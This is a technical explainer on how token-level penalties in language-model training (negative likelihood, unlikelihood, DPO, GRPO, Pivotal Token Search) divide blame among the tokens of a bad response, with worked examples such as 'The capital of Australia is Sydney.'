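# Credit assignment in token-level penalties on bad responses

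## How a bad response is penalized token by token

Credit assignment, in language model training, is the problem of working out how much each part of a response contributed to the reward or penalty given to the whole. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After a first round of training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model further on judgments of its responses, such as whether an answer is correct, false or rude. Each judgment applies to a whole response, but training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. The simplest methods penalize a false sentence by lowering the probability of every token in it, even though it may contain only one false word and a dozen others that any true sentence on the subject would share.

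The term "credit assignment" predates language models. By 1961, researchers were using it for a problem with programs that played chess and checkers. Such a program learns only at the end of a game whether it won, and someone has to decide how to divide the credit for that one result among a vast number of moves. Dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit, works only when the decisions are nearly independent of one another.

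### From the response to its tokens

At every position the model computes a score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities depend on the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before that position. Write pₜ for the probability that the model gives, at position t, to the token that actually stands there. The probability of the whole text is then the product of these numbers, which is how Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, set it out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

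log π(response) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

Suppose a model gives the seven tokens of an invented response, "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 (for "Sydney") and 0.90 (for the full stop). The probability of the whole response is their product, about 0.22. Its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms, about −1.53, of which "Sydney" contributes −1.20.

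Training changes the model's parameters in small steps along a gradient, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A step that lowers the log-probability of the response is therefore the sum of seven steps, one for each token given its prefix. The sum doesn't identify "Sydney" as the error, so a trainer who wants the model to keep "The capital of Australia is" and lose only the last word needs that information from another source.

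### Four penalties with one weight

Negative likelihood is the simplest penalty. Ordinary training raises log p for each token of a good text, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Negative likelihood instead minimizes log p for each token of a bad response. This loss has no lower bound, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Unlikelihood, which Welleck and colleagues introduced to stop models from repeating themselves, uses the loss −log(1 − p), which falls to its minimum of zero as p approaches zero.

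Welleck and colleagues combined their penalty with ordinary training on the correct token at the same position. A bad response usually comes with no such token. The trainer knows that "Sydney" is wrong, but the data do not contain "Canberra" unless someone writes a correction. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) write that both losses reduce the probability of the unwanted token without specifying where that probability should go.

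Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, works on pairs. For each prompt there is a chosen response and a rejected one, and training raises the first relative to the second, with both measured against a reference model (normally the model as it was before this stage). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the gradient. On the rejected side it is the gradient of the response's whole log-probability, multiplied by two numbers that every token shares. One is a constant β. The other, s here, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the model currently ranks the pair:

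s = σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen), where r̂ = β log(π / π_ref)

and σ is the logistic function. A model identical to its reference has s = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the default in that work, each token of the rejected response thus starts with a factor of 0.05. As training widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, s shrinks towards zero and the penalty fades, on the full stop and on "Sydney" alike.

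Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt instead of using fixed pairs. It scores each response, then computes its advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and six of eight responses are correct, each wrong response has an advantage of −1.73. If only two of the eight are correct, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, so a failure is penalized more heavily on a question the model usually gets right. When all eight responses receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the group provides no learning signal.

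*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage when the reward depends only on the outcome. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO the same way. A negative advantage therefore pushes down the probability of the entire wrong response, including any correct intermediate steps. This is due more to the reward than to GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a separate reward for each reasoning step, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it.

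The strength of the GRPO penalty also depends on how the loss is averaged. The original formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong response of 100 tokens with the same advantage. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement-learning libraries now average over all tokens in the group, which removes that difference. With either method, the penalty has the same strength for every token within a response.

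When several updates reuse the same samples, GRPO also uses clipping, which stops it from pushing a token down once the token's probability has fallen by a set fraction since sampling. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model, used each batch of samples for only one update, so clipping had no effect. The gradient for such an update is the advantage times the gradient of log p.

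All four penalties share one form. Let wₜ be a weight on token t, a the size of the negative advantage, and N the number of tokens over which GRPO averages.

| Penalty | Loss on token t | Factor on the gradient of log pₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood | wₜ log pₜ | wₜ |
| Unlikelihood | −wₜ log(1 − pₜ) | wₜ pₜ / (1 − pₜ) |
| DPO, rejected response | β s wₜ log pₜ | β s wₜ |
| GRPO, negative advantage | a wₜ log pₜ / N | a wₜ / N |

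The DPO row holds s at its current value. A designer could instead put the weights inside the comparison with the chosen response, which would also change s. The GRPO row describes the first update after sampling and omits a separate term that penalizes drift from the reference model.

If wₜ = 1 for every token, the penalty is uniform. If every weight is either 0 or 1, the weights form a token mask. In the example, the mask is 1 on "Sydney" and 0 on the other six tokens. Weights between 0 and 1 let a trainer who is unsure which tokens are at fault spread the penalty among them. Welleck and colleagues already used a kind of mask, since their penalty on generated text applies only to tokens inside a repeated run of words. *DeepSeekMath* comes close to the general form. It writes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as a single sum over tokens, where each term is the gradient of log p times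 a "gradient coefficient" that may differ from one token to the next. The weight wₜ is one factor of that coefficient.

### The push on the logit

As the table shows, the four penalties still differ in how evenly they apply across tokens when every weight is 1, because unlikelihood has an extra factor, p/(1 − p), that varies from token to token. The effect of this factor is easiest to see in the logits, one step before the probabilities.

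Let z be the logit of the penalized token, and zⱼ the logit of some other token at the same position, with probability pⱼ. The softmax gives p = exp(z) / Σ exp(zₖ), where the sum runs over the vocabulary, so

log p = z − log Σ exp(zₖ)

Under negative likelihood with weight 1, the loss on a penalized token is log p, where p is the token's probability. Its derivative is 1 − p with respect to the token's logit z, and −pⱼ with respect to the logit zⱼ of any other token with probability pⱼ. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it lowers z in proportion to 1 − p and raises each zⱼ in proportion to pⱼ.

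For unlikelihood, multiply both results by p/(1 − p). The downward push becomes

(1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = p

and each other logit rises by p pⱼ/(1 − p). Welleck and colleagues reach the same p in their own gradient analysis, scaled by the coefficient that sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary training.

DPO and GRPO behave like negative likelihood here because each multiplies the push of 1 − p by a factor that is the same for every token of the response.

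Under either loss, the upward pushes on the other tokens' logits at a position add up to the downward push on the penalized token's logit, and each is proportional to the probability that the token already has. If the model gave "Melbourne" 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.20 after "The capital of Australia is", a penalty on "Sydney" would raise the logit of "Melbourne" twice as much as that of "Canberra", so penalizing one wrong answer can make another more likely.

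### Where the push falls in the Sydney example

In the table below, each of the seven tokens has a weight of 1. The percentages are shares of the total downward push, which is 1.01 for negative likelihood and 5.99 for unlikelihood.

| Token | p | Push, negative likelihood (1 − p) | Share | Push, unlikelihood (p) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.9% | 0.90 | 15.0% |
| capital | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 0.95 | 15.9% |
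| of | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 16.5% |
| Australia | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 16.4% |
| is | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.0% | 0.97 | 16.2% |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.70 | 69.3% | 0.30 | 5.0% |
| . | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.9% | 0.90 | 15.0% |

"Sydney" takes about 69% of the push under negative likelihood and about 5% under unlikelihood. The response, verdict and weights are the same in both cases, so the choice of loss alone changes how the blame is divided among the tokens. Unlikelihood with uniform weights is equivalent to negative likelihood with weights of p/(1 − p), which in this sentence are 0.43 for "Sydney" and 99 for "of".

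If a mask keeps only "Sydney", both losses push only on that token, though with different strengths (0.70 against 0.30). This partly defends unlikelihood, because its bias towards common tokens does most harm when the penalty covers the whole response, and much less when someone has already identified the bad token.

The logit shares measure the push on each token's logit, not the resulting change in its probability. A token at 0.99 is on the flat part of the softmax, where a sizable change in its logit changes its probability only slightly. If only the token's own logit moves, by a small step, its probability changes by about p(1 − p) times the push. By that measure, "Sydney" accounts for 87% of the total drop under negative likelihood and 19% under unlikelihood, a less extreme contrast than its logit shares of 69% and 5%.

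Training can't adjust the logit of "of" at one position without affecting anything else, because the same parameters produce the logits at all seven positions and in every other text the model will write. Pushes from different tokens may reinforce each other or partly cancel in those parameters. In DPO and GRPO, the good responses also produce opposing pushes on any wording they share with the bad one. The example doesn't show these effects.

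Negative likelihood pushes hardest on improbable tokens, whether or not they are errors, so the 69% is not evidence that it singles out errors. If the response had been "The capital of Australia is, surprisingly, Sydney." and "surprisingly" had a probability of 0.02, that harmless word would have received a push of 0.98, more than "Sydney" did.

The push from negative likelihood also does not weaken as the penalty takes effect. Once training has lowered the probability of "Sydney" from 0.30 to 0.03, negative likelihood pushes its logit down with a force of 0.97, while unlikelihood pushes with a force of 0.03. This can degrade a model's output, as Rafailov and colleagues found with a baseline that raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, without DPO's fading factor s. (They call this baseline "unlikelihood", but its loss on the rejected response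 is log p, which is negative likelihood.) They used it in an experiment on film reviews but left it out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because most of its output was meaningless. One sample summary consists almost entirely of the word "when".

They attribute the failure to minimizing likelihood without a constraint, which is consistent with the arithmetic. But the models had at most 6 billion parameters and the penalty covered entire responses, so penalizing harmless tokens could have contributed as much to the failure as the lack of a constraint.

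When the model is confident in a mistake, the wrong token no longer happens to receive a larger share of the push. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.95 in the original sentence and the other six tokens keep their probabilities, its share is about 14% under both negative likelihood and unlikelihood, about the same as if the trainer divided the push equally among the seven tokens.

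## When harmless tokens are damaged and when the damage cancels

The objection to the uniform penalty, which token masks and token weights are meant to answer, has four premises:

1. Most tokens in a bad response are harmless.
2. A uniform penalty lowers the probability of these harmless tokens.
3. Nothing else in training offsets this.
4. The model is worse for it.

The claim that most tokens in a bad response are harmless fits factual errors. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", six of the seven tokens are harmless, all but "Sydney". The claim fits an insult or a page of gibberish less well, because such a response may contain nothing a trainer wants to keep.

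Taken alone, the penalty at any one position lowers the probability of a harmless token there, because it pushes down the logit of whatever token is in that position. The drop can be tiny, as it is for "of" in the Sydney example under negative likelihood, and the token's final probability depends on every other push in the same update.

The objection that penalties damage harmless tokens depends heavily on whether other training signals offset the penalty. In DPO and GRPO they often do, because both methods train on good responses alongside bad ones.

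### Openings that good and bad responses share

Take a DPO pair in which the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the rejected one ends in "Sydney." The DPO gradient is proportional to the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response's. Written out token by token, the two log-probabilities are

chosen: log p(The) + … + log p(is) + log p(Canberra) + log p(full stop after "Canberra")

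rejected: log p(The) + … + log p(is) + log p(Sydney) + log p(full stop after "Sydney")

The first five tokens have the same prefixes in both responses, so their terms are identical and cancel exactly in the subtraction, whatever the model's parameters. On this pair, unmasked DPO therefore behaves as if the shared opening were masked. The full stop's terms do not cancel, because its prefix contains "Canberra" in one response and "Sydney" in the other.

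GRPO produces a similar effect across a group. Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. When several responses begin with the same words, their advantages add up in the gradient for those words, and the sign of the total determines whether the words become more or less likely.

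| Responses that share the opening | Total advantage |
|---|---|
| All four | 0 |
| The right one and one wrong one | +1.15 |
| Two wrong ones only | −1.15 |

GRPO leaves an opening unchanged if the whole group shares it, and reinforces one that the right response shares with only one wrong response. The last row shows the harmful case, where the two wrong responses share a correct first step and make their mistakes later. GRPO still penalizes that step, because the right response happened to begin differently.

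*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes the same arithmetic in terms of a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. The paper proves that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to using a process reward model in which each shared prefix is a step and its reward is the mean reward of the responses that begin with it. In the table, these means are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, and the group mean is 0.25.

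This cancellation is consistent with *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which proves that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage and concludes that GRPO distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones but not good tokens from bad ones within a rollout. The theorem concerns the advantage within a single response, whereas the cancellation appears only after summing over the group. Once a response has diverged from all the others, it shares no further prefixes with them, and the theorem fully describes its remaining tokens.

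The table also assumes that a token counts equally in every response, which is untrue of the original GRPO loss because it divides by response length. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss. If the right response has 200 tokens and the wrong ones have 400 each, the total for the opening common to all four is 1.73/200 − 1.73/400, which is positive. If the lengths are swapped, the total is negative. The opening then becomes more or less likely because of the response lengths, regardless of its merit.

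Some cancellation may also occur without identical prefixes. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that the same word in different responses often moves the model's parameters in similar directions. Right and wrong responses have advantages of opposite sign, so these shared movements partly cancel when training adds them up. The paper measured which parts of speech gained log-probability during training. With updates on right responses alone, the gains were concentrated in template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. GRPO, which uses both right and wrong responses, shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. This comparison does not directly show what happens when training uses only wrong responses, although the same reasoning suggests that template tokens would then receive much of the penalty.

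### Why the average push can be zero

Even without a shared opening, a harmless token may receive no systematic penalty if the model has freshly sampled the responses. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model writes "So" with probability 0.7 and "Thus" with probability 0.3, that a correct answer is equally likely after either, and that training penalizes only the wrong responses, with strength a.

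When a wrong response contains "So", the penalty moves the logit of "So" by −0.3a. When it contains "Thus", the penalty on "Thus" raises the logit of "So" by 0.7a. Since "So" turns up in 70% of these responses and "Thus" in 30%, the average push on "So" is

0.7 × (−0.3a) + 0.3 × 0.7a = 0

The general form takes one line. Let pᵥ be the probability of token v at a given position, and sum over the vocabulary:

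Σ pᵥ ∇log pᵥ = Σ ∇pᵥ = ∇ Σ pᵥ = ∇1 = 0

Averaged over the model's own choices, the gradient of a token's log-probability is zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves the average at zero. If the expected advantage is the same whichever token the model picks, it acts as such a constant, so the choice contributes nothing to the average gradient. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to reduce noise, since a trainer can add any term that does not depend on a decision to that decision's reward without changing the average gradient.

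So with fresh samples, a uniform penalty pushes tokens that don't affect the outcome at random, rather than steadily lowering their probability. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update in GRPO into a part due to the token's own contribution and a part due to all the other tokens. For a token with little influence on the answer, the second part dominates.

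This noise grows with the number of decisions. *Critical-State RL* (2026) analyzes a simplified task with K decisions, each of which succeeds half the time. Crediting every decision with the combined result gives the same expected gradient as crediting each with its own result. But the signal-to-noise ratio of the advantage falls by a factor of √K, and the number of samples needed for an equally accurate gradient grows in proportion to K. With 100 decisions, the ratio is a tenth of what it would be with separate credit. The decisions in this task do not influence one another, whereas an early mistake in a written proof affects everything after it, so the result is better evidence for how the noise grows than for how large it is in practice.

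Noise can still do lasting damage. If random updates push a word's probability close to zero, the model will rarely write it again, and new samples will contain little that could raise its probability.

### Where the zero average breaks down

The derivation needs the wrong responses to contain each harmless token as often as the model currently writes it. Stored responses don't meet that condition for long. Let d be the share of stored bad responses that contain a token at a given position, and p the model's current probability for it. Under negative likelihood with strength a, the average push on the token's logit is

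−a(d − p)

With fresh samples and a neutral token, d equals p and the push is zero. If 70% of the stored responses contain "So" and the model also starts at 0.7, the push is zero at first. But if another update lowers the probability to 0.65, the push becomes −0.05a and lowers it further. At 0.75 the push would be upward, so a small disturbance in either direction grows. If the data contain a single bad response for each prompt, d is 1 for every token in it, and the push is downward from the start. The objection to uniform penalties is strongest in this setting. GRPO moves closer to this setting whenever it takes several updates from the same samples.

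Removing the good responses causes a different problem. In the group of four, without the right response, the opening common to the other three has a total advantage of −1.73 instead of 0. If the wrong responses are fresh, the average push over many groups is still zero, as in the example with "So" and "Thus", which used only wrong responses. But that average now depends on rare events. Suppose a harmless first word has a probability of 0.99. In about 92% of groups of eight wrong responses, all eight start with it, and each lowers its logit by 0.01a. A response without the word raises the logit by 0.99a. Most updates therefore lower the logit slightly, and a few raise it much more. With a right response in the group, the advantages of an opening shared by all would cancel exactly.

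When groups are small, training can penalise a step that helps. For example, a first step might appear in half of all responses and raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 30%. In groups of four with exactly one right response, the step's total advantage is negative about 34% of the time, which happens when the right response lacks the step and at least one wrong response contains it. The total still averages about +0.23 over such groups, so training favours the step in the long run.

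Because positions share parameters, a penalty at one position can also affect others. Jiang and colleagues write the change in the logits at one position, to first order, as a sum of the pushes at all positions, each weighted by how strongly the two positions depend on the same parameters. A neutral token adds nothing to that sum on average, but a wrong token such as "Sydney" contributes to it. Penalizing "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" may therefore also make it less likely in a true sentence about the Opera House. A perfect token mask would not prevent this, because the push comes from the bad token itself.

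### The words after the mistake

In DPO, shared parameters affect even the tokens that appear in both responses, such as the full stop in the Australian pair. Suppose the full stop's probability is 0.95 after "Canberra" and 0.90 after "Sydney". The chosen response pushes it up by 0.05, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.10. If the two positions were so similar that they shared the same logits, the net push would be −0.05, and the full stop would lose probability even though it is equally harmless in both sentences.

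Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* for pairs of responses that differ in one token in the middle. After one DPO step, the chosen response's tokens before the difference keep their probabilities, the differing token becomes more likely, and the tokens after it become less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more the probability of the whole chosen response can fall. The proof assumes that each token of the ending is more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one, as in the example of the full stop.

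They call the underlying effect gradient entanglement. Write g₊ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, g₋ for that of the rejected one, and ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ for their inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities approximately by

chosen: C(‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩)

rejected: C(⟨g₊, g₋⟩ − ‖g₋‖²)

where C is the learning rate times the factor βs. The chosen response rises only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g₊‖², and the rejected one falls only if it is smaller than ‖g₋‖². Take squared lengths of 4 and 9. With an inner product of 3, the chosen response changes by +1C and the rejected one by −6C, which is what a trainer would want. With an inner product of 5, the changes are −1C and −4C. DPO has widened the gap between the responses, as its loss requires, while making both less likely.

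If the chosen response's gradient has the larger norm, the probabilities of both responses can rise instead. Penalizing a rejected response therefore does not guarantee that the response becomes less probable, let alone that each of its tokens does.

On a dataset of human comparisons between summaries, Yuan and colleagues saw the chosen and rejected responses become more likely together in one run and less likely together in another, which trained Mistral 7B with DPO. They also trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. The chosen response gained probability when the responses were single words, "Positive" against "Negative", but lost probability when both continued with identical words. It lost more when those words were "sentiment based on my judgement" than when they were just "sentiment". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions,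 while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

The order of these results fits the theory, but the theory doesn't fully account for them. In the two datasets with common endings, the measured gradients met the condition under which the chosen response's probability should rise, yet it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest the small-step approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the link between common endings and lost probability better than it supports the exact threshold.

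### The token that ends a response

The end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response, is about as harmless as a token can be. Good and bad responses both end with it, but after different prefixes, so it does not cancel out in a DPO pair. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on about 64,000 pairs and compared each token's average log-probability before and after. Among the tokens they ranked, all of which appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token had the largest drop.

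The drop was larger at smaller values of β, which let the model move further from its reference. Outputs also generally became longer, and at the best value of β they were about 75% longer than the original model's. At that value, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that corrects for length, rose from 7.57 to 16.25.

Liu and colleagues interpret the change as a learned preference for longer output. If the preferred responses in the data tended to be longer, then ending early was part of what made a response bad, and the end-of-sequence token was not harmless there. We can't tell from the measurement alone whether this explanation is right or whether a shared token was damaged by accident. But it shows that a common token's probability can fall sharply even as the model improves on the usual test.

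### Whether the model ends up worse

A drop in the probability of harmless tokens is a warning sign, but it may barely change what the model writes. For example, a model that writes "is" with probability 0.97 instead of 0.99 will produce almost the same text. In experiments, preference training has sometimes lowered the likelihood of correct responses, but showing that the model has become worse requires evidence about its answers.

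Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared training on right responses alone, wrong responses alone, and both together. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and, for the combined runs, DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The outcome depended on the model:

| Model | Right responses only | Wrong responses only | Both |
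|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Reward improved | Reward improved | Improved most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse | Improved steadily |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fell sharply, then recovered; the model learned to guess answers | Fluctuated; output eventually became garbled | Improved |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the text became garbled because constant penalties move probability away from common tokens and towards others, including irrelevant ones, which is close to the arithmetic above. Other models also degenerate when trained only on wrong responses. But penalties on wrong responses preserved variety in the output and led to longer solutions, and models trained only on wrong responses did better on held-out problems than those trained only on right ones.

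Zhu and colleagues reported in an earlier 2025 paper that training on wrong responses alone consistently improved the chance of finding a correct answer within several attempts. Tang and colleagues found that, with 32 attempts, this training at best matched DAPO, and did so only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. They conclude that the earlier finding is limited to certain models.

In theory, the two one-sided methods should start out much alike. The probabilities of a right and a wrong response add up to 1, so lowering the wrong ones and raising the right ones have the same expected gradient if the samples are fresh and the weights are fixed and equal in size. Tang and colleagues' runs did not always meet these conditions. They sampled in batches of 512 and updated the model in mini-batches of 32, so many updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. The two methods also differ in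 noise. The experiment therefore shows that training on negatives without positives can go wrong in practice, but it does not isolate damage to harmless tokens as the cause.

Another of their results weighs against the objection. Their method, A3PO, increases the penalty on the most probable tokens of wrong responses at the start of training. Many of these tokens must be harmless, since grammar and routine calculation are highly predictable. Yet A3PO beat DAPO on the average of five reasoning benchmarks for all three models: 40.4 against 36.3, 48.7 against 44.1, and 63.4 against 60.1. The extra penalty probably helps by keeping a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. But A3PO also increases the reward on improbable tokens of right responses, which may account for as much of the gain. The method gradually removes the extra weights, because keeping them for too long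 could make performance collapse.

### Penalizing every token on purpose

Some researchers who have token weights still choose a uniform penalty. In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images, using 20 unlabelled examples per task. Without correct answers to check against, they estimate how much each token depends on the image and on the question by removing each in turn and measuring the drop in the token's likelihood. They use these scores and the model's confidence to decide which responses training should favour.

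Tokens that depend on both the image and the question receive more of the credit in a favoured response, but every token in a disfavoured response receives the full penalty. The stated reason is that every part of a disfavoured response should be suppressed.

There is a good case for penalizing every token when the trainer can't tell which one is at fault. A model that miscounts the giraffes in a picture may produce a number that depends strongly on both the picture and the question. The dependence score would mark that number as well supported, so a mask that spared well-supported tokens would spare the mistake. A uniform penalty produces many false positives but avoids this false negative.

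With a 4-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues raised average accuracy on four tasks from 56.40% to 57.14% by weighting the credit in favoured responses. Both the weighted and unweighted versions penalized disfavoured responses uniformly, so the experiments don't show whether a uniform penalty works better than a more selective one.

Weighting tokens in only the right responses or only the wrong ones also disturbs the cancellation within a group. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose all four responses open with the same stock phrase, and the phrase has a weight of 0.5 in the right response. Its total advantage is then 0.5 × 1.73 − 1.73, or −0.87, instead of the zero it would be with uniform weights. If the phrase were masked only in the wrong responses, the total would be +1.73, and training would reinforce a phrase that did nothing to make the answer right.

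## What makes a token the bad one

A trainer who wants to penalize only the bad token first has to decide what makes a token bad. Researchers use at least four definitions, which often pick out different tokens in the same response:

1. A reader marks the token as wrong.
2. It is the first token after which no acceptable continuation remains.
3. It lowers the chance that the response will eventually succeed.
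4. Penalizing it costs good responses little.

The reader in the first definition can be a person or another model. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in faulty reasoning steps, at most three in any step. In one example, a hunter kills 12 cougars and three times as many wolves. The model under study writes "3 * 3 = 9" for the wolves, when it should have multiplied 3 by 12. Only the second "3" is wrong. The later lines do the addition correctly, but the total is wrong because it includes the 9.

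Taken literally, the second definition fits almost no token before the end of a response, because a model can always write "that was wrong" and start again. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang et al., 2024) uses a version based on what the model does in practice. It samples 64 continuations after each token of a wrong solution and defines the "critical token" as the first one after which all 64 fail, provided that fewer than 5% succeed from any later point. Critical tokens appeared in all 100 wrong solutions examined from MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Success may still be possible after a critical token, because if 1% of continuations succeeded, all 64 samples would still fail about 53% of the time.

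The fourth definition concerns how penalizing a token affects good responses, rather than whether the token is at fault. As with gradient entanglement, the effect depends on the inner product of two gradients, here those of a good response's log-probability and of the penalized token's. The penalty does little or no harm to the good response if this inner product is close to zero or negative. That can be true of a token with nothing wrong with it, such as a rare flourish that good responses never use. Penalizing a token that is at fault, such as "Sydney", can still harm good responses if it also makes the token less likely in true sentences.

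The sign of the penalty doesn't show which tokens are bad either. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* compared token probabilities before and after a single GRPO update. Right and wrong responses had very similar proportions of tokens whose probabilities rose and fell, although the responses' advantages had opposite signs.

### Blame as a loss of value

The third definition allows exact arithmetic. Let Vₜ be the probability that the response succeeds if the model continues from the prompt and the first t tokens. V₀ is the chance of success before the model has written anything. Once the response is complete, V is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Token t changes V by

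δₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

and a negative change is the token's blame. When we add up the changes for a response of T tokens, the intermediate values cancel:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T = V_T − V₀

Suppose a user asks for half of 14, plus 5. The answer is 12, but the model writes "Half is 8 so 13". V is 0.60 before the first token, then 0.60, 0.58, 0.10, 0.10 and 0 after each of the five tokens.

| Token | V before | V after | Change |
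|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.10 | −0.48 |
| so | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | −0.60 |

The total is −0.60, which is the final outcome, 0, minus the starting V of 0.60. The token "8" accounts for −0.48, or 80% of the total. A uniform penalty equal to the whole total would put −0.60 on each of the five tokens. That is not far from −0.48 for "8", so the two methods differ mainly in the penalties they give the other four tokens.

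The token "13" gets a sixth of the blame, even though 8 plus 5 is 13, because the model still had a 10% chance of going back and correcting itself after "8" and no chance after "13". A reader would probably mark "8" as the bad token, but Lin and colleagues' test would pick "13", because V doesn't reach zero until then.

V before a token is the average of V after each token the model might choose, weighted by their probabilities. If the model chose a token with probability p, and V_other is the average V after the alternatives, then

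V_before = p V_after + (1 − p) V_other

V_before − V_after = (1 − p)(V_other − V_after)

If "8" had a probability of 0.40, V would average 0.90 after the alternatives, and the loss would be 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. A token with probability p can lower V by at most 1 − p, because V_other − V_after can't exceed 1.

This limit matters most when the model is confident in a mistake. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" can lower V by at most 0.05. The earlier tokens need not have lowered V either, because it may have been low from the start. A reader would immediately mark "Sydney" as the error, even though V barely changes there.

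One remedy is to compare a token with an alternative instead of with the average. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) takes the success rate after the token the model wrote and subtracts the success rate after the best alternative. If "Sydney" always fails and "Canberra" always succeeds, the difference is −1 however confident the model was. The paper applies the measure only where the top token is less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, which would exclude this case. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) also measures how success rates differ between candidate tokens at the same point.

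### Pivotal Token Search

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, turned changes in V into training data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Their method, Pivotal Token Search, works as follows:

1. Estimate V for a prefix by sampling many completions and counting how many succeed. For mathematics the check is a known answer, and for code it can be a set of tests.
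2. Compare V at the two ends of a response. If it has changed by more than a threshold, split the response in two and repeat the comparison on each part.
3. Stop when the change across a part is below the threshold or the part is a single token. A single token with a large change is pivotal.
4. Build a DPO pair whose prompt is the question plus everything before the pivotal token. The chosen response is one token that raises V, and the rejected response is one token that lowers it.

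The Phi-4 Technical Report gives the example of a GPT-4o solution to a MATH problem, where the chance of success started at 0.31. It estimates that chance after each token from 529 sampled completions, and counts a token as pivotal if it changes the chance by at least 0.2. The word "negative" made success likely, and a later token, "(a)", lowered the chance again. GPT-4o had given "negative" a probability of 0.31, and its top choice at that position was "product", at 0.66. It had given "(a)" a probability of 0.12, and its top choice there was "(b)", at 0.88.

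Abdin and colleagues use this solution to explain why they avoid full-length pairs. If it were the chosen response in ordinary DPO, training would push up the logit of every token in it in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The harmful "(a)" would get a push of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the helpful "negative". Many other tokens in the solution were less probable than "negative", and their pushes would add noise. Abdin and colleagues also argue that comparing token probabilities between two texts means little once they have diverged substantially, so the signal should come from the first tokens after the split.

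A one-token pair also controls where the probability goes. The two tokens share a prefix, so the softmax's normalizing term cancels when DPO subtracts their log-probabilities:

log p_chosen − log p_rejected = z_chosen − z_rejected

Training on a pair of tokens pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down by the same amount, and it pushes no other logit at that position. A penalty on "Sydney" alone would also raise the logit of "Melbourne", but pairing "Sydney" with "Canberra" as the chosen token avoids this.

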